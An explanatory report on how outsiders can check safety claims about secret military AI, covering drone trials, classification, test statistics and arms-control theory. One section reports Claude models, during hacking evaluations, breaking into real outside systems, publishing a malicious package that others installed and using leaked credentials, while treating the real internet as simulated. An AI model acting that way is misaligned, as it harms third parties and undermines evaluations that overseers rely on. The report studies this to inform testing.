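# Verifying Safety Claims About Military AI Systems That Outsiders Cannot Inspect

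## The systems, the secrecy and the people who want assurance

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to find and rank targets and, in some weapons, to steer the final attack. They generally say that they have tested these systems, that the systems are reliable and that a human stays in charge. Most people with reason to care whether these claims are true cannot see the test records, the software or the weapon. How far secrecy leaves them with nothing but trust, as people often argue, depends on what an armed force keeps secret, from whom, and what kind of checking they have in mind.

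In this report, the *holder* is the state or armed force that has a military AI system and makes a safety claim about it. An *outsider* is anyone with a stake in the claim but no right to examine the system.

### One claim, and what it would take to check it

In September 2026 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announced the results of a drone trial it ran with Brave1, the country's defence innovation cluster (*Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*). Seven companies brought drones carrying modules that take over the last part of an attack. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, detect and lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. To pass, a company needed two hits in at most three attempts. Six passed and were recommended for procurement. The ministry also said that successful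 AI-guided strikes had increased tenfold since the start of the year and that a human still makes the decision to strike.

For a defence ministry this is a fairly generous announcement, since it gives the scenario and the pass mark. Someone who wanted to check it would still have to see a good deal more:

- which companies took part, and which version of its software each one flew
- the result of every attempt, including those of the company that failed and any flight that the organisers discounted
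- the light, the weather, the speed of the vehicle, and whether anyone was jamming the drones
- what else was on the range (a module that locks on to the only vehicle in an empty field has not had to tell an armoured car from a farmer's van)
- who scored the hits, and whether that person had an interest in the outcome
- some proof that the modules the army later buys run the same software as the ones in the trial

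The trial was meant to help the ministry buy drones quickly, and its pass mark is based on hits. The announcement gives no figure for how often a module targets the wrong object, which is probably the first thing someone worried about safety would ask for.

LB.ua reported in *Brave1 explains how it tests drone auto-targeting on moving ground targets* (2026) that the drones had to acquire the target independently and strike it without operator involvement, but the ministry says that a human decides. These statements can both be true if the human decides early, for instance by launching the drone at a known column of vehicles, or if the pilot approves the target just before handing over control. Neither account makes clear which happened, and the difference determines what kind of weapon this is.

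### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

An *autonomous weapon* is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by an operator. The Israeli-made Harpy is a long-serving example. Its crew launches it towards an area, where it circles until it picks up an enemy radar signal and then dives on the source. This definition follows the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) summarises. The directive has separate terms for weapons that an operator watches and can stop ("human on the loop") and weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected ("semi-autonomous").

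A *decision-support system* is software that proposes or ranks targets or actions and leaves the final decision to a person. Israel's forces have used such systems to generate targets in Gaza. The public knows of them mainly through investigative journalists, who reported on two called Gospel and Lavender. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, notes that Israel has released little about how its systems work, while maintaining that it does not use AI to select targets without human involvement.

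A real system can have features of both. The HX-2, a drone from the German company Helsing, is a loitering munition: it flies to an area, searches for a target and destroys itself in hitting it. In *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026), a Ukrainian commander who flies it told DW that the crew normally steers towards a target that a reconnaissance team has found, but that the HX-2 can also identify targets by itself. Once the pilot confirms the choice, the drone flies on alone. In American terms that makes it semi-autonomous. Anyone assessing its safety has to consider both how good the software's suggestions are and what the drone does after the pilot confirms one. The commander also said that the HX-2 cannot detect whether a target has already been destroyed.

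States have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that at the 2025 talks in Geneva, India, Japan and Singapore wanted the term to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets, because they feared a looser wording would include guided missiles. Most other states thought that selecting a target already includes identifying it. The disagreement affects safety claims because a government can truthfully deny having autonomous weapons under one definition while fielding them under another.

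### How classification works

The United States publishes its rules for keeping secrets, so they make a convenient example. Other armed forces run broadly similar systems.

Under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), an official may classify information only if they can identify or describe the damage that its disclosure would do to national security. Information is Confidential if disclosure would cause damage, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. The subjects that qualify for classification include weapons systems and the vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems.

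To read a classified file, a person must have a favourable eligibility decision, have signed a nondisclosure agreement and *need to know* the information for their work. Even a colonel with a Top Secret clearance is not entitled to read a drone's test report if their work is on submarines. A *special access programme* further restricts a subject to a small group of people. Only a few senior officials can set one up, normally after finding that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the ordinary rules for its classification level will not protect it. An agency may refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists if its existence is classified.

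Under the order, officials also may not classify something to hide a violation of law, an administrative error or an embarrassment, and they should leave it unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need to classify it. But these limits are hard for outsiders to invoke. The order encourages challenges from "authorized holders", meaning people who can already read the document. Anyone else can ask for a declassification review, but has to describe the document well enough for the agency to find it, which is hard for someone who has never seen it.

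A weapon's existence is often public while its test results are secret. The Department of Defense's *DoDM 5200.45* (2025), a manual for the officials who write classification guides, treats the fact that the United States possesses a system separately from how well the system performs. It lists details that may need protection, including accuracy, limitations, miss distance, failure rates and susceptibility to jamming, as well as the dates, locations, plans, raw output and conclusions of tests. None of these details is automatically secret. But while knowing that a drone exists may frighten an enemy, reading its test report would tell them at what range it loses its target and how much jamming that takes.

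Officials who follow the manual also consider whether to publicise a performance figure as a show of force or protect it to hide weaknesses. Whoever holds the figures therefore has respectable reasons to release good ones and withhold bad ones. The guides that record these choices are closed to the public even when they contain nothing classified, so an outsider often cannot tell whether a missing figure is good or bad.

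In late 2025, the German armed forces would not discuss drone hit rates until they had a good one to report. The HX-2 and its competitor, Stark Defence's Virtus, were publicly known, but the results of their comparative trial at Munster that October were secret. When the results leaked, the armed forces declined to comment, citing security. Then, as Kohanets and Frolova recount in *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate*, the head of the armed forces, Carsten Breuer, announced that both drones had hit their targets more than 90% of the time in recent tests. Press reports had meanwhile put the effectiveness of some of the systems at 30%.

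### Legislators, allies, treaty partners and the public

Legislators need an answer because they approve the funding. In February 2026 the budget committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, had to decide on both drones. The ministry's plan could have grown to 4.3 billion euros, according to DroneXL (2026). The committee approved first contracts of about 269 million euros for each company and attached conditions. Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement* reports that these capped spending at a billion euros per manufacturer and required the ministry to return for approval before releasing more money. Such conditions give a committee leverage it can use without understanding the software.

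Access to secret programmes varies a good deal among legislators, even within a single parliament. The U.S. Code's *Special access programs* entitles the defence committees to a yearly report with a brief description of each special access programme, its milestones and its costs. The report need not include test results, though a committee may ask for them. If the Secretary of Defense decides that including any of the required information would harm national security, the withheld details go only to the chair and senior minority member of each committee and subcommittee, at most twelve of the 535 members of Congress.

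An ally has more practical worries, since its soldiers may have to stand near the weapon or it may be thinking of buying some. It sees what the holder chooses to share, but unlike a member of parliament it has an army and test ranges, so it can sometimes test the weapon itself. The US Army did this with the HX-2 during an exercise in Lithuania. Großwald's *US Army Evaluates Helsing's HX-2 Loitering Munition at Project Flytrap in Lithuania* reports that the drone scored 15 hits and two near misses in 17 flights, some of them under jamming. The Jerusalem Post reported that British evaluators were present in Kenya when the Virtus missed on both attempts and one aircraft caught fire. An ally that remains unconvinced can decline to buy the weapon or keep its troops away from it.

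Some treaty partners are rivals, who would rather the weapon did not work well. They want to know whether its holder is keeping a promise, such as leaving a human in control. No treaty is yet devoted to autonomous weapons, so there are no inspectors to send. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol requires many states to review the legality of new weapons, but each state reviews its own. A treaty partner therefore has to rely on the other side's declarations and its own spies and satellites. It can block a text it dislikes in the Geneva talks, which run by consensus. Bruun and colleagues count 42 states that said in September 2025 they were ready to move to negotiations, while others consider existing law sufficient. A state that does not believe its rival's assurances can also build the same weapon, which arms control is supposed to prevent.

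The public sees the least of how these systems perform. Ukrainian soldiers who spoke to DW had found several shortcomings in the HX-2 that they did not want to make public, and Helsing did not answer when the broadcaster asked for the current hit rate. Citizens of the holder state can vote, campaign, publish and request documents. People who live where the weapon flies have the most at stake, but they usually cannot vote in the country that operates it.

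Some information still gets out. The German newspaper Welt learned of a Ukrainian document, submitted to the German defence ministry, that recorded five hits in 14 HX-2 attacks, as Militarnyi relayed in *WELT*. News readers could therefore find hit rates of 36% from the front, 88% from the American exercise and "more than 90%" from a German general. These figures may be consistent, since conditions differed and the software may have too. Helsing told DW that the drone had not yet flown often enough at the front for a fundamental judgment. But readers cannot tell which figure describes the drone that Germany is buying.

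### Testing, checking, openness and answering for harm

Discussions of military AI run together several activities that can each exist without the others.

To engineers, *verification* means checking a product against its specification, and *validation* means checking that it does the job its users need in the conditions where they need it. A laboratory can verify that a camera resolves a truck at 500 metres. Near Pokrovsk, DW's reporter watched a crew struggle with a motor that would not start and then abort the flight under cloud. Validation is meant to find such problems before a system is used in war. American policy requires testing such weapons in realistic conditions, but the maker and the holder do all of this work for themselves.

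When used here without the engineering label, *verification* means the checking of a claim by someone other than the party that makes it. The US Army's flights in Lithuania come close to this for the HX-2's ability to hit targets, but Breuer's statement does not, however careful the German tests were.

*Transparency* is the release of information by those who have it. Marijan separates internal transparency, where a force's own operators understand what their system does, from external transparency, where the force shares information with allies or more widely. She finds that militaries are much more willing to provide internal transparency, and thinks an outside audit of these systems is unlikely. Transparency and verification can each exist without the other. Ukraine's ministry published its test scenario, but nobody outside can confirm the result. An inspector with full access could confirm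 a result and publish only that confirmation.

*Accountability* means that some person or state answers for harm after it has happened. The states in the Geneva talks agree that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines" (quoted by Bruun and colleagues). A government can honour this and stay secretive, by admitting a mistaken strike and compensating the family without disclosing how often the software errs. It can also field a thoroughly tested weapon and refuse to answer for anyone the weapon kills. But accountability depends partly on evidence about the system, because an inquiry without records of what the software showed the operator will struggle to establish whether the person or the program made the mistake.

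The argument over Israel's targeting systems shows how easily people talk past each other when they confuse accountability, transparency and verification. The government's assurance that humans are involved in selecting targets mostly concerns accountability. Its critics are asking for transparency, because they want to know how the systems work. Even if Israel gave them a full technical description, they would still need someone to verify it.

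## What a safety claim says and what testing can show

Armed forces often describe a weapon as tested and safe. No trial result could contradict that description, because it doesn't specify what was tested or what would have counted as unsafe. A checkable *safety claim* states that a named version of a system, used in specified conditions, will cause a defined kind of failure no more often than a given rate. The claim also needs a level of statistical confidence, because testers see only a sample of a weapon's possible uses.

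Here is an invented safety claim for the kind of drone module Ukraine tried out in September 2026: "We are 95% confident that version 4.2, used in daylight over open farmland, locks on to a civilian vehicle in no more than 1 attack in 1,000."

### The parts of a claim

A maker can send new code to a drone overnight, and trials of the old version are then only indirect evidence about the new one. Retraining on the same data can also produce a different model. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets rules for operational tests of AI, in which ordinary users try a system in realistic conditions. It requires testers to account for differences caused by retraining and to consider the effects of compressing a model to run on other hardware.

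The conditions include weather, terrain, jamming, traffic and the crew. A company's engineers, flying their own product on a familiar range, will probably get better results than soldiers who learned to use it a month earlier.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a failure. Ukraine's trial counted hits, so a drone that broke off its attack because it could not identify the object in view would have failed, while one that guessed correctly would have passed. A safety test might well reverse those results. Failure is harder to define for decision-support systems. The law of war forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military advantage, and no simple accuracy score can measure that, as Callahan (2025) points out in *The Practical Role of 'Test and Evaluation' in Military AI*. Callahan, who works at Scale AI, suggests giving such systems simulated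 tactical problems and checking whether they propose, for example, a smaller munition when a school is nearby.

A rate needs a unit, such as attacks, hours or objects examined. Software that wrongly flags only 1 object in 1,000 will still produce about 50 false targets a day if it examines 50,000 civilian vehicles daily.

Confidence in a measured hit rate depends mostly on the number of trials. At the usual 95% confidence level, the HX-2's 15 hits in 17 flights in Lithuania are compatible with a true hit rate between about 64% and 99%. Ukraine's pass mark of two hits in at most three attempts is even looser. A drone that hits half the time has an even chance of passing, and one that hits 80% of the time will fail about one test in ten. A ministry in a hurry to buy drones may reasonably accept that, but an outsider doesn't learn much from a pass.

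### What a run without failures shows

If testers see no failures, the trials put an upper limit on the failure rate but don't show that it is zero.

Let *p* be the probability that the system fails on any one trial, and assume that the trials are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. The chance that a single trial goes well is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* of them in a row go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester then asks how large *p* could be before a clean run became implausible. By convention, "implausible" means a chance of 5%, which gives the equation

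(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05. The right side is very nearly −3, and for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, derives it the same way. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* credits the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and recommends it to surgeons, who face the same problem when a new operation has not yet harmed anyone.

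After 300 clean trials, the limit is 3/300, or 1%. The true rate may be far lower, but the trials cannot show that. If the true rate were 1%, an army that used the weapon 10,000 times could expect about 100 failures. Lowering the limit to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials (2,995 exactly, according to the documentation for the Python library "reliability"). If one trial fails, the testers need roughly 4,700 in total to support the same limit.

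Three thousand live attacks would use up 3,000 loitering munitions, so testers have a strong incentive to use recorded images and simulators instead. The Department of Defense manual accepts simulation as a complement to live data if testers have validated the simulator. Until they do, a limit established in simulation applies only to simulated attacks.

Independent trials are also hard to run. Three hundred passes over the same truck on the same sunny afternoon may provide little more evidence than one pass, because whatever helped the first pass succeed probably helped the others.

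Some failures are rare but very serious. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reviews simulations from 2024 in which language models made decisions for imaginary countries. The models chose peaceful actions more often than escalation, but most of them occasionally chose a violent action, or even a nuclear one. A few dozen test runs could easily miss these rare choices.

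### Why the mix of objects changes the error rate

Target-recognition software can err by missing a military object or flagging a civilian one. Suppose a recogniser detects 99% of military objects, wrongly flags 1% of civilian ones, and examines 10,000 objects in each of two places.

| | Half the objects are military | 1 object in 100 is military |
|---|---|---|
| Military objects | 5,000 | 100 |
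| Military objects flagged (99%) | 4,950 | 99 |
| Civilian objects | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| Civilian objects flagged (1%) | 50 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 1% | 50% |

On a battlefield full of armour, 1 in 100 of the software's flags is wrong. Half of the same software's flags are wrong in a town where civilians own nearly everything that moves, because many more civilian objects can set off false alarms there.

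Engineers use the word *precision* for the share of flagged objects that really are targets, and here it drops from 99% to 50%. *Recall*, the share of real targets that the software finds, stays at 99%. So does *accuracy*, which the manual defines as the percentage of correct classifications over a specific dataset. A holder could therefore report 99% accuracy, quite honestly, for a system whose flags are wrong half the time. (In the town, software that never flagged anything would also score 99%.)

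The example's fixed false-alarm rate of 1% is optimistic, because the rate depends on what the civilian objects look like. Callahan describes a convoy of identical commercial pickup trucks in a region where both civilians and irregular fighters drive them. A system that easily tells tanks from tractors may do little better than chance on those trucks. Callahan thinks testers should try it on thousands of similarly ambiguous scenarios before anyone relies on it.

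### One clean campaign out of ten

The rule of three also assumes that outsiders hear about every trial. Suppose a system's true failure rate is 1% and its holder runs ten separate campaigns of 100 trials each. The chance that a given campaign has no failures is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. The chance that all ten campaigns contain a failure is 0.63¹⁰, or about 1%. The holder is therefore about 99% likely to have at least one campaign without a failure to announce, even though it should expect about ten failures across all 1,000 trials.

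An outsider who hears only of the clean campaign would apply the rule of three and conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 3%. That conclusion is true here, but the 95% confidence is not justified. A system with a true failure rate of 3% would produce at least one clean campaign out of ten about 39% of the time, while the calculation allows for only 5%.

Organisers can leave out trials without lying. They may discount a test campaign because it rained, because the crew was new, or because the maker has since fixed the fault. Each reason might be good, but an outsider who has never heard of the omitted trials cannot judge it unless the holder published a fingerprint of the full test plan in advance.

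### Why results may not carry over to war

These calculations apply to the conditions of the trials. With most weapons, some extrapolation from the test range to the battlefield is reasonable. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* argues that extrapolation is much less reasonable with AI, because the tasks are more complex, the surroundings less predictable and the failures harder to foresee. AI systems also tend to be brittle, meaning that they work badly outside the circumstances they were built for, and the operator may not notice when that happens. The paper favours gradual fielding, in which an armed force first certifies a few functions and continues testing the rest.

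An enemy who captures a drone will look for its weak points, so random trials can understate how often it will fail in combat. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 random trials could occur nearly every time once the enemy learns which paint pattern or decoy causes it. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, said "the adversary always gets a vote" and warned that systems rushed out to beat China will fail to work as intended on the battlefield.

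The American leadership has since chosen speed. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, wants its forces to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. Its AI strategy lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and sets up a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Under the strategy, the department is to treat delay as a bigger danger than fielding AI that does not behave quite as intended. To support a limit of 1 failure in 1,000 for each new model within those 30 days, testers would have to complete 100 trials a day without a single failure. Results for the previous model would still provide some evidence, but nobody has a good way to measure how much.

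The operator is also part of the system. Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025) warn in *Code, Command, and Conflict* of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice even when it is wrong. Someone who has watched the recogniser in the table get 99 flags in 100 right may keep approving its flags after the unit moves into the town, where half of them are wrong. A test of the software alone would not reveal this, but the Department of Defense manual requires testers to evaluate whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour.

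### Models that treat the real world as a test

Language models raise a further problem because they can pick up clues about whether they are being tested. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses the term *evaluation awareness* for cases where a system detects that it is being evaluated. The worry is that a model will behave better while it is being watched, although in 2026 something close to the reverse happened.

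*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, disclosed that the company's Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident and a much fuller analysis. In all four, the prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the worst case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and fifteen outside systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked by one of those systems to enter a real security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model mostly described the internet as simulated.

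Anthropic at first treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models had mistaken real targets for part of the exercise. By September it considered that interpretation too generous. Its researchers took the outputs the model had received during the incident and showed them, one at a time, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident itself, the model had clearly identified the evidence as real in its reasoning at about 1% of its steps. When the researchers replayed parts of the incident with stronger hints that the targets were real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions changed little. Telling it outright that the host was on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by its original route.

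The researchers also rebuilt the scenario as a proper simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. Anthropic is cautious about these figures, partly because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour and partly because a model that concluded it was in a simulation would have been correct. It also acknowledges that it had no warning of misbehaviour this severe from its pre-release audits.

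A safety claim also has to account for whether the model treats its surroundings as real, a condition of use that testers cannot easily set. If a model is more careful when it detects a test, the measured failure rate will be too low. If it is more reckless when it treats its surroundings as an exercise, the test may overstate the general danger and still miss the worst case, in which the model mistakes a real operation for an exercise. Anthropic suspects that training in simulated environments may bias models towards concluding that they are in one. Armed forces also train in simulators, and the Department of War's strategy includes projects to expand AI simulation and to develop AI agents for work ranging "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

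The parallel is limited because these were hacking exercises, run without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its released models, and because the image recogniser in a small drone does not reason about its situation. The problem concerns language models acting as agents, so for now it is more relevant to headquarters software than to the HX-2.

A record of safe use can add confidence when tests are weak, but a new weapon has no such record, and incidents can go unnoticed. In March 2026 METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from sabotage by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already spent weeks in public use without a major incident. Anthropic did not discover until August that an early version of that model had broken into outside systems in January. The break-in happened during a test, so it does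 not contradict METR's remark about public use. But the company's first search, through about 141,000 transcripts, missed it, and an armed force with less complete records could miss much more.

### Proposed standards for testing military AI

The most useful provision in the Department of Defense manual is probably its rule that testers must keep an independent set of examples that the developers never see, so that nobody can train a model to pass. The set must be operationally representative and include both familiar and unfamiliar examples. Testers also get access to the training data, record unexpected behaviour, and watch for "drift" after fielding, when real conditions no longer resemble the data. But the manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until methods for testing them mature.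 It therefore does not cover language-model agents like those in the Anthropic incidents.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers the earlier tests that developers run while building a system, and the Department of Defense (2025) issued a companion for autonomous systems later that year. According to Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare*, the defence act for 2026 requires a new framework for testing and overseeing models. GAO, Congress's audit office, reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon planned to revise its weapon-testing policies by the end of the year. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* criticises the department for having no standardised, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI, and proposes continuous testing with shared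 tasks and metrics.

Most proposals from outside government call for testing to continue for as long as a system is in service. Callahan would add specialist "red teams" that try to trick systems into breaking the law of war. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cautions in *Safe and Effective* (2025) that good technical scores may not mean good performance in operations, so testers and operators should keep revising the metrics together. It also wants contracts to require suppliers to disclose which parts of a system use AI, because testers may otherwise not know it is there.

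Mishra and colleagues call for international testing standards, and a group of American, Chinese, Indian and European experts has at least agreed on 22 practices after nearly two years. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises them. They include testing in conditions as close as possible to deployment, identifying potentially catastrophic errors in advance, and looking for new hazards before moving a system to a new setting. The group also wants states to publish aspects of how they test. Agreement between Chinese and American experts is useful, but none of the practices sets a failure rate or a number of trials. A state could follow them all and still announce only that its weapon was tested and safe.

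### The minimum an outsider needs

For a test result to mean anything to someone who was not there, the holder first has to fill the gaps that Ukraine's announcement left, such as the software version, the physical conditions and who scored the attempts. It also has to disclose at least:

- the definition of failure
- who operated the system, what the mock enemy did to defeat it, and what share of the objects it examined were military
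- the number of trials and the number of failures, with missed targets and false alarms listed separately
- every trial or campaign left out of the total, and the reason
- for a language model, what the testers did to find out whether it could tell that it was in a test

General Breuer gave a hit rate of more than 90% for the two German drones but not the number of flights. Nine hits in ten flights would be compatible with a true hit rate as low as about 55%, while 900 hits in 1,000 flights would put it at 88% or higher.

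## Why proof of safety and secrecy conflict

The German armed forces could have said how many flights General Breuer's figure of more than 90% was based on without helping anyone shoot the drones down. But Russian officers could use a list of the flights that missed, with the weather and jamming on each, to learn which conditions make the drones fail.

The idea that secrecy leaves outsiders with nothing but trust depends on records like that list. Set out as an argument, it has three premises:

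1. An outsider can rely on a safety claim only if they, or someone they have reason to trust, can examine the evidence for it.
2. Examining the evidence reveals facts that an enemy could use.
3. No state will accept that exposure.

If all three are true, an outsider can only take the holder's word or refuse it.

It is hard to dispute that someone has to examine the evidence, but the outsider need not do it in person. A parliament could appoint a *cleared reviewer*, someone with a security clearance who reads the secret file and reports back. The evidence also need not come from the holder. Between the world wars, the naval powers limited one another's battleships without inspectors. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers provided enough evidence.

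Spies can observe much less about software than about physical weapons. Fujimoto and Benz point out that arms-control checks rely on physical measurements that trained experts can validate, and that AI has nothing comparable. Methods for examining the inside of a neural network have not yet produced evidence that experts would generally accept. Looking at a parked HX-2 doesn't show how often it mistakes a tractor for a tank. Most of the useful evidence is in the test records, which the system's holder keeps.

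### What an enemy could do with the evidence

Test records contain many kinds of facts, and some would help an enemy far more than others.

| Fact | What an enemy could do with it | What an outsider learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions in which the system fails | Create those conditions, with smoke, decoys or paint | Where nobody should use it |
| Limits of the sensors | Stay out of range or hide from the camera | Whether the tests matched the battlefield |
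| Overall failure rate and number of trials | Plan a little better, but not cause a failure | How much the safety claim is worth |
| Test procedures | Look for situations that the testers left out | What the failure rate means |
| Whether a review took place | Almost nothing | Whether anyone checked at all |

An army has good reason to keep a system's failure conditions and sensor limits from the public. It has very little reason to hide whether anyone reviewed the system, since admitting that nobody did would mostly just embarrass the army.

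Failure rates are harder to categorize. Suppose a drone hits 99% of its targets in clear weather and 63% in fog, and a quarter of its test flights took place in fog. Its overall hit rate is 90%. An enemy who sees only the overall rate learns that the drone is dangerous, but one who sees the separate rates will wait for fog. The outsider needs the separate rates too, because a safety claim has to state the conditions it covers. Even a well-worded claim reveals something, because an army that vouches for its software "in daylight over open farmland" hints that it is less sure about towns at night.

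The risk of publishing a failure rate also depends on the kind of failure. An enemy crew can learn something about its chances of survival from a hit rate, but much less from the rate at which the software locks on to civilian vehicles. Yet the Ukrainian ministry and General Breuer both published results based on hits. If protecting soldiers were the only consideration, one might expect them to publish the civilian rate and withhold the hit rate.

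Whether test procedures can be published safely depends on how detailed they are. Ukraine published its test scenario, apparently without fear of helping Russia. Publishing the test images would be less sensible, because an enemy could see which disguises the testers hadn't tried.

So only some of the evidence would help an enemy if outsiders examined it. Cryptographers hope to shrink the sensitive part further with *zero-knowledge proofs*, procedures that convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

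### The case for secrecy

On 30 July 2026, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports from its website, according to the watchdog group POGO. None of the reports was classified, and the latest, the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), dated from March. Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* quotes the Defense Department's explanation that adversaries could use AI to "compile disparate, unclassified data points" into detailed profiles of American vulnerabilities.

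This is a serious argument. One report might mention that a sensor struggled in dust, another that its replacement was late, and a third that the weapon had gone to a desert unit anyway. None of these facts would do much harm alone. A team of analysts used to need a long time to search 25 years of reports for such connections, but a language model can now do much of that work quickly. The argument also counts against sorting facts one at a time, as the table does, because the harm from releasing a fact depends on what the enemy already knows, which the official releasing it usually cannot find out.

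Every copy of a drone may run the same model, so a trick that fools one could fool the whole fleet until the maker retrains the model and the army retests it. Marijan warns that too much openness about how a system works could show attackers how to interfere with it or poison its training data with misleading examples.

Publishing the evidence for a safety claim could even harm the civilians the claim is supposed to protect. If an enemy learned what makes a target-recognition system mistake a bus for a troop carrier, it could deliberately cause that mistake and film the result. A government also cannot take back a weakness it has published, so keeping quiet preserves its option to disclose later.

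This gives some justification for what the Pentagon did in July with respect to future reports, but very little with respect to old ones, since any competent intelligence service would have downloaded those years ago. On 17 August, POGO found that anyone who had the address could still open the files on the Pentagon's site, and it posted its own copies. At the end of that month, Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reported that access to the official collection now required a card issued by the Defense Department.

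### How much monitoring a state will accept

States sometimes accept exposure. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. They later exchanged telemetry, the data that a missile transmits during a test flight. For 25 years, the Pentagon also published at least some of its weapons' faults. But states refuse exposure often enough that their refusals need explaining.

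Coe and Vaynman explain them with a model in which one state might secretly arm and a rival wants to be sure that it does not. Both would gain from a deal that spared them an arms race. Let τ be the chance that the rival detects a secret weapons programme in a given period. For a deal to work, τ has to be high enough that cheating does not pay, which the authors call the transparency requirement. Leaving out the model's discount for future gains, it is

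[λ + τ(1 − λ)] *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that the secret programme succeeds within the period, *G* is the cheat's gain if it does, and *k* is the programme's cost. *S* is the benefit of the deal, which the cheat loses when the rival finds out. The rival can find out either because the finished weapon appears or because monitoring detects a programme that has not yet succeeded.

With the invented values *S* = 1, *G* = 5, *k* = 0.1 and λ = 0.1, the right side is 0.4, so monitoring has to catch at least one secret programme in three. If λ doubles to 0.2 because the weapon has become easier to build, and nothing else changes, monitoring has to catch at least seven in eight.

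Openness also has an upper limit, the security requirement. Inspectors looking for forbidden weapons may also see permitted ones, the layout of the base and the gaps in its defences. Above some level of openness, the rival would gain more by using this knowledge to attack than by keeping the deal. If that level is τ = 0.6, a deal is possible when monitoring must catch one programme in three, but not when it must catch seven in eight. In the second case, both states would still be better off with a deal, but no level of inspection would satisfy both.

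Coe and Vaynman's starkest case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the service that protected him. He had reason to worry, because the United States was trying to have him overthrown and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide. Coe and Vaynman argue that without the conflict between transparency and security, Iraq could have let the inspectors in and the 2003 war would not have happened.

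Their theory is about whether a state is building weapons, so it needs some adjustment to fit safety claims. An inspector who counts missiles learns how well they perform only as a side effect, which careful procedures can limit. Someone checking a safety claim needs to learn about performance, so the sensitive information is much closer to the answer they need, which makes the problem worse. But the model's upper limit exists because the monitoring state might attack. A parliamentary committee will not attack its own army, and with an ally the main danger is a leak. The conflict should therefore be milder for legislators and allies than for rival treaty partners, or for the public, which can learn nothing without the enemy learning it too.

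### What silence says about a weapon

Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told Responsible Statecraft that hiding the test reports was "proof positive that the weapons that we're producing are garbage." Many people reason this way about secrecy in general, assuming that the army would publish the results if they were good.

Economists have a well-known version of this argument, which CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) calls the "unraveling" argument. Suppose that the quality of weapons is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each holder knows the quality of its own weapon, can reveal it truthfully or stay silent, and wants outsiders to think as well of the weapon as possible. If every holder stayed silent, outsiders would assume the average quality, 0.5, so holders with better weapons would reveal their quality. Outsiders would then know that the undisclosed weapons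 were all below 0.5 and averaged 0.25, so holders with weapons between 0.25 and 0.5 would reveal their quality too. This would continue until only holders of the very worst weapons had nothing to gain by revealing their quality.

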